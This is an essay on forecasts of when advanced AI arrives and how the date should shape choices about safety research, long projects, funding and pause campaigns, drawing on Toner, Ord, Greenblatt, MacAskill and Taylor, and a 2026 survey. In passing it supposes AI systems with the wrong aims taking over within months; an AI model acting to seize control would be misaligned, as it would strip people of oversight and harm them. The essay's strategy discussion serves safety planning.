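People deciding whether to prepare for AI need a forecast of outcome but only a rough forecast of timing. In Lifland's table from 2022, moving the median date for AGI about 12 years earlier raised the total risk from about 50% to 52%. A government that ignored a 50% risk would be very unlikely to act on a 52% risk. Yudkowsky and Soares claim no special knowledge of the date on their If Anyone Builds It site, but they still urge humanity to react soon.

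If advanced AI is far enough away, its arrival date can settle whether to prepare for it now. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that people once disagreed sensibly about this. Before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant that human-level AI might come within 10 or 20 years. People who believed this wanted to start immediately on safety research, company security and international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of such AI in the next 30 years and preferred to work on existing problems, such as biased software and surveillance. Even a cautious forecast needed a long defense then, and Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

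By 2025, many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. Preparations can take that long, so Toner thinks people with short and long timelines both now have reason to begin. Toner's recommendations include better ways to measure and understand AI systems, independent checks on companies, and more technical expertise in government.

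One reader objected that timelines had shortened only in technology circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". But Toner's argument doesn't depend on everyone expecting advanced AI soon. LEAP's experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050 if it comes this century, still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (0.80 × 25%). Her argument does, however, rebut only one reason for waiting, the belief that advanced AI is far off. Someone who is sure that advanced AI will be harmless has no reason to prepare for a catastrophe, whenever they expect the AI to arrive.

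### Planning for many dates at once

Choosing what to work on requires more information about the date, but it doesn't require settling on a single year. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that everyone's distribution should be similarly broad. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and anyone confident of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong.

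Ord adds that even forecasters known for predicting early dates spread their probability widely. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65%.

Not everyone accepts Ord's argument from disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, whose views had influenced Kokotajlo, put even odds on AI research being fully automated within five years, and said that deferring to other experts wouldn't make his dates much later. His position is reasonable if he understands the evidence better than they do, but most people have no good way to tell whether they are in that position. Ord also gave his dates before METR reported on Anthropic in November.

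Ord expects officials to misuse a broad forecast in two ways. A minister who hears that experts don't know the date may feel free to pick a convenient one, or may wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks that by the time they agree, only a hasty response will be possible.

A broad forecast calls for several kinds of work. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* and Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's Forethought essay on leverage give examples.

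| Work | Most useful if advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Within a few years |
| Detailed plans that use today's safety techniques | Within a few years |
| US government policy | At almost any date |
| Building a community of AI safety researchers in China | In the mid-2030s or later |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | In the mid-2030s or later |
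| Introducing high school and college students to the field | In the mid-2030s or later |

### What a five-year project loses

People often make the mistake of dropping a long project because AI might arrive before they finish it. Ord once did this himself, when he thought it was too late to start another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, including the time to sell, write and publish it. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

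Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good and a five-year project would do 10 if it finished before transformative AI arrives. With a 20% chance that AI comes first, the long project is worth 0.80 × 10 = 8 units on average. Even with a 50% chance, it is worth 5. The long project would beat the quick one if finishing it did more than 1.25 units of good in the first case, or more than 2 in the second. Ord notes that people dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes pointless, but feeling foolish afterward doesn't show that they chose badly.

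His examples of long projects are encouraging, but both succeeded, so they don't show how often a five-year project turns out ten times as good as a quick one. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, but he now meets people who work on such risks because they read it.

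### Does work on early arrival achieve more?

The calculation above assumes that a unit of good is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Many people who work on AI safety think the same amount of work reduces the risk more if it is aimed at an early arrival. Greenblatt made this case in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove, and that fewer people are working on it now than will be working on AI safety later. It is also easier to plan for, because today's companies and techniques will probably still be the important ones. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early.

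*Timelines to what?*, an essay from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, shows how leverage can reverse a decision. In its example, someone must choose between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% more effective.

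The author then replaces that one date with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The job and the degree are equal after 2036, so the last 40% is left out of the comparison. If work in each period counts in proportion to these shares, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. But the author gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, which raises the job's score to 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and leaves the degree's at 63.

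On these figures, the job is the better choice if early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work. The author's factor of three is a guess, adapted from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question.

The same method can test Ord's five-year project. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before the project pays off, and let L be the leverage of work in those early worlds compared with later ones. If the quick project helps whenever AI arrives, the long project has to be at least

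1 + L × p / (1 − p)

times as good. The table gives the result for three values of each. The highest leverage, nine, is the ratio between the earliest and latest periods in *Timelines to what?*, where work after 2036 counts only a third as much as work in 2029–2036.

| Chance that AI comes first | Equal leverage | Early work has 3 times the leverage | Early work has 9 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
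| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 37 |

A long project that is ten times as good as the quick one easily beats it at Ord's 20%. At 50%, the two tie if early work has nine times the leverage. At 80%, the long project loses if early work has more than 2.25 times the leverage. The date therefore matters a great deal to this decision, but so does the quality of the long project, which people can often judge better than the date.

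Ord accepts much of the argument about leverage. He agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He also thinks governments should do far more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people already in the field have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. When the option that looks best before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after accounting for them. He thinks individuals can prepare for different dates as long as the field as a whole covers all the plausible ones. Someone well placed to help this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution should take it.

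One reader of his essay doubted that the field is hedging against early AI. The reader complained that many researchers work on problems other than alignment as if they had decades, and that too few people try to delay AI.

MacAskill and Taylor doubt that early work always has more leverage. A later arrival gives people more time to gather money, researchers and knowledge. They report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would make it two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. They also estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% better after an arrival around 2035 than after one by the end of 2027, partly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more if AI arrives later. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point for a 2035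 arrival would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points for a 2027 arrival.

They think skilled researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, and so should focus on early dates. Donors may do better to plan for somewhat later dates, because new organizations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. They favor focusing on arrivals more than ten years away for work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover.

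A person's forecast of the outcome also affects which arrival dates they should focus on. Delaney points out that someone with a low p(doom) may think most of the danger comes from unusually early arrivals, in which case they should work on those. Someone with a very high p(doom) may think only later arrivals offer a real chance of a good outcome.

Suppose a project doubles the odds of survival whether AI arrives early or late. An optimist who puts survival at 60% after an early arrival and 98% after a late one would see these figures rise to 75% and 99%, so nearly all the benefit comes if AI arrives early. A pessimist who starts with 1% and 30% would see them rise to 2% and 46%, so nearly all the benefit comes if AI arrives late. If both think early and late arrival are equally likely, and each must choose between a project that helps only if AI arrives early and one that helps only if it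 arrives late, the optimist should choose the first and the pessimist the second.

### How the summit's respondents would spend money

The survey of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security shows a similar split among people who work on these risks. The organizers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average answer for a takeover by AI with the wrong aims was −0.14, slightly in favor of fewer resources. But respondents who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially toward fewer.

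The date seems to divide people more clearly here than in their estimates of the risk, which correlated only weakly with the date. MacAskill and Taylor's reasoning might explain why. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think governments and companies will have taken up the problem by then, so an extra dollar does more good elsewhere. The respondents agreed much more about people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on that problem.

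Someone could vote for spending less and still think the danger is large, because the question was about changes from current spending. One critic also suspected that some respondents imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, while others voted to expand nearly everything.

### When the date drives the demand

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that if the Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. Ideally, they want the whole industry to pause first and governments to make an international agreement afterward.

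They wanted slower development before their date moved. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that by August they had already published their plan for 2040 and a proposal for regulating the pace of American companies. At that point Lifland did not expect even the Automated Coder until 2030. The new date mainly changed how soon they think people must act. It also makes a quick pause by companies more important, because a treaty with reliable inspections could easily take longer than the year they think is left.

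The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar demand that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Both demands depend on the date and on the fear that such AI will have the wrong aims. Someone who shares that fear but expects automated research in 2040 might prefer to spend the next few years negotiating a treaty and building the equipment to enforce it.

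In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the protest group PauseAI US argues that people should pay much less attention to dates. The leader thinks the risk has been too high and too close for years, and that an indefinite pause is worth seeking under almost any forecast. They also argue that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably a bad one. They have watched people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse.

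One reader replied that better forecasts would still help people choose what to do, and that forecasts have already led people in government to take AGI seriously. The reader is right that timing matters even for a pause. A campaigner can demand a pause in any year, but has to decide whether to spend this year persuading a few companies to stop or building support for a law that might pass in five years.
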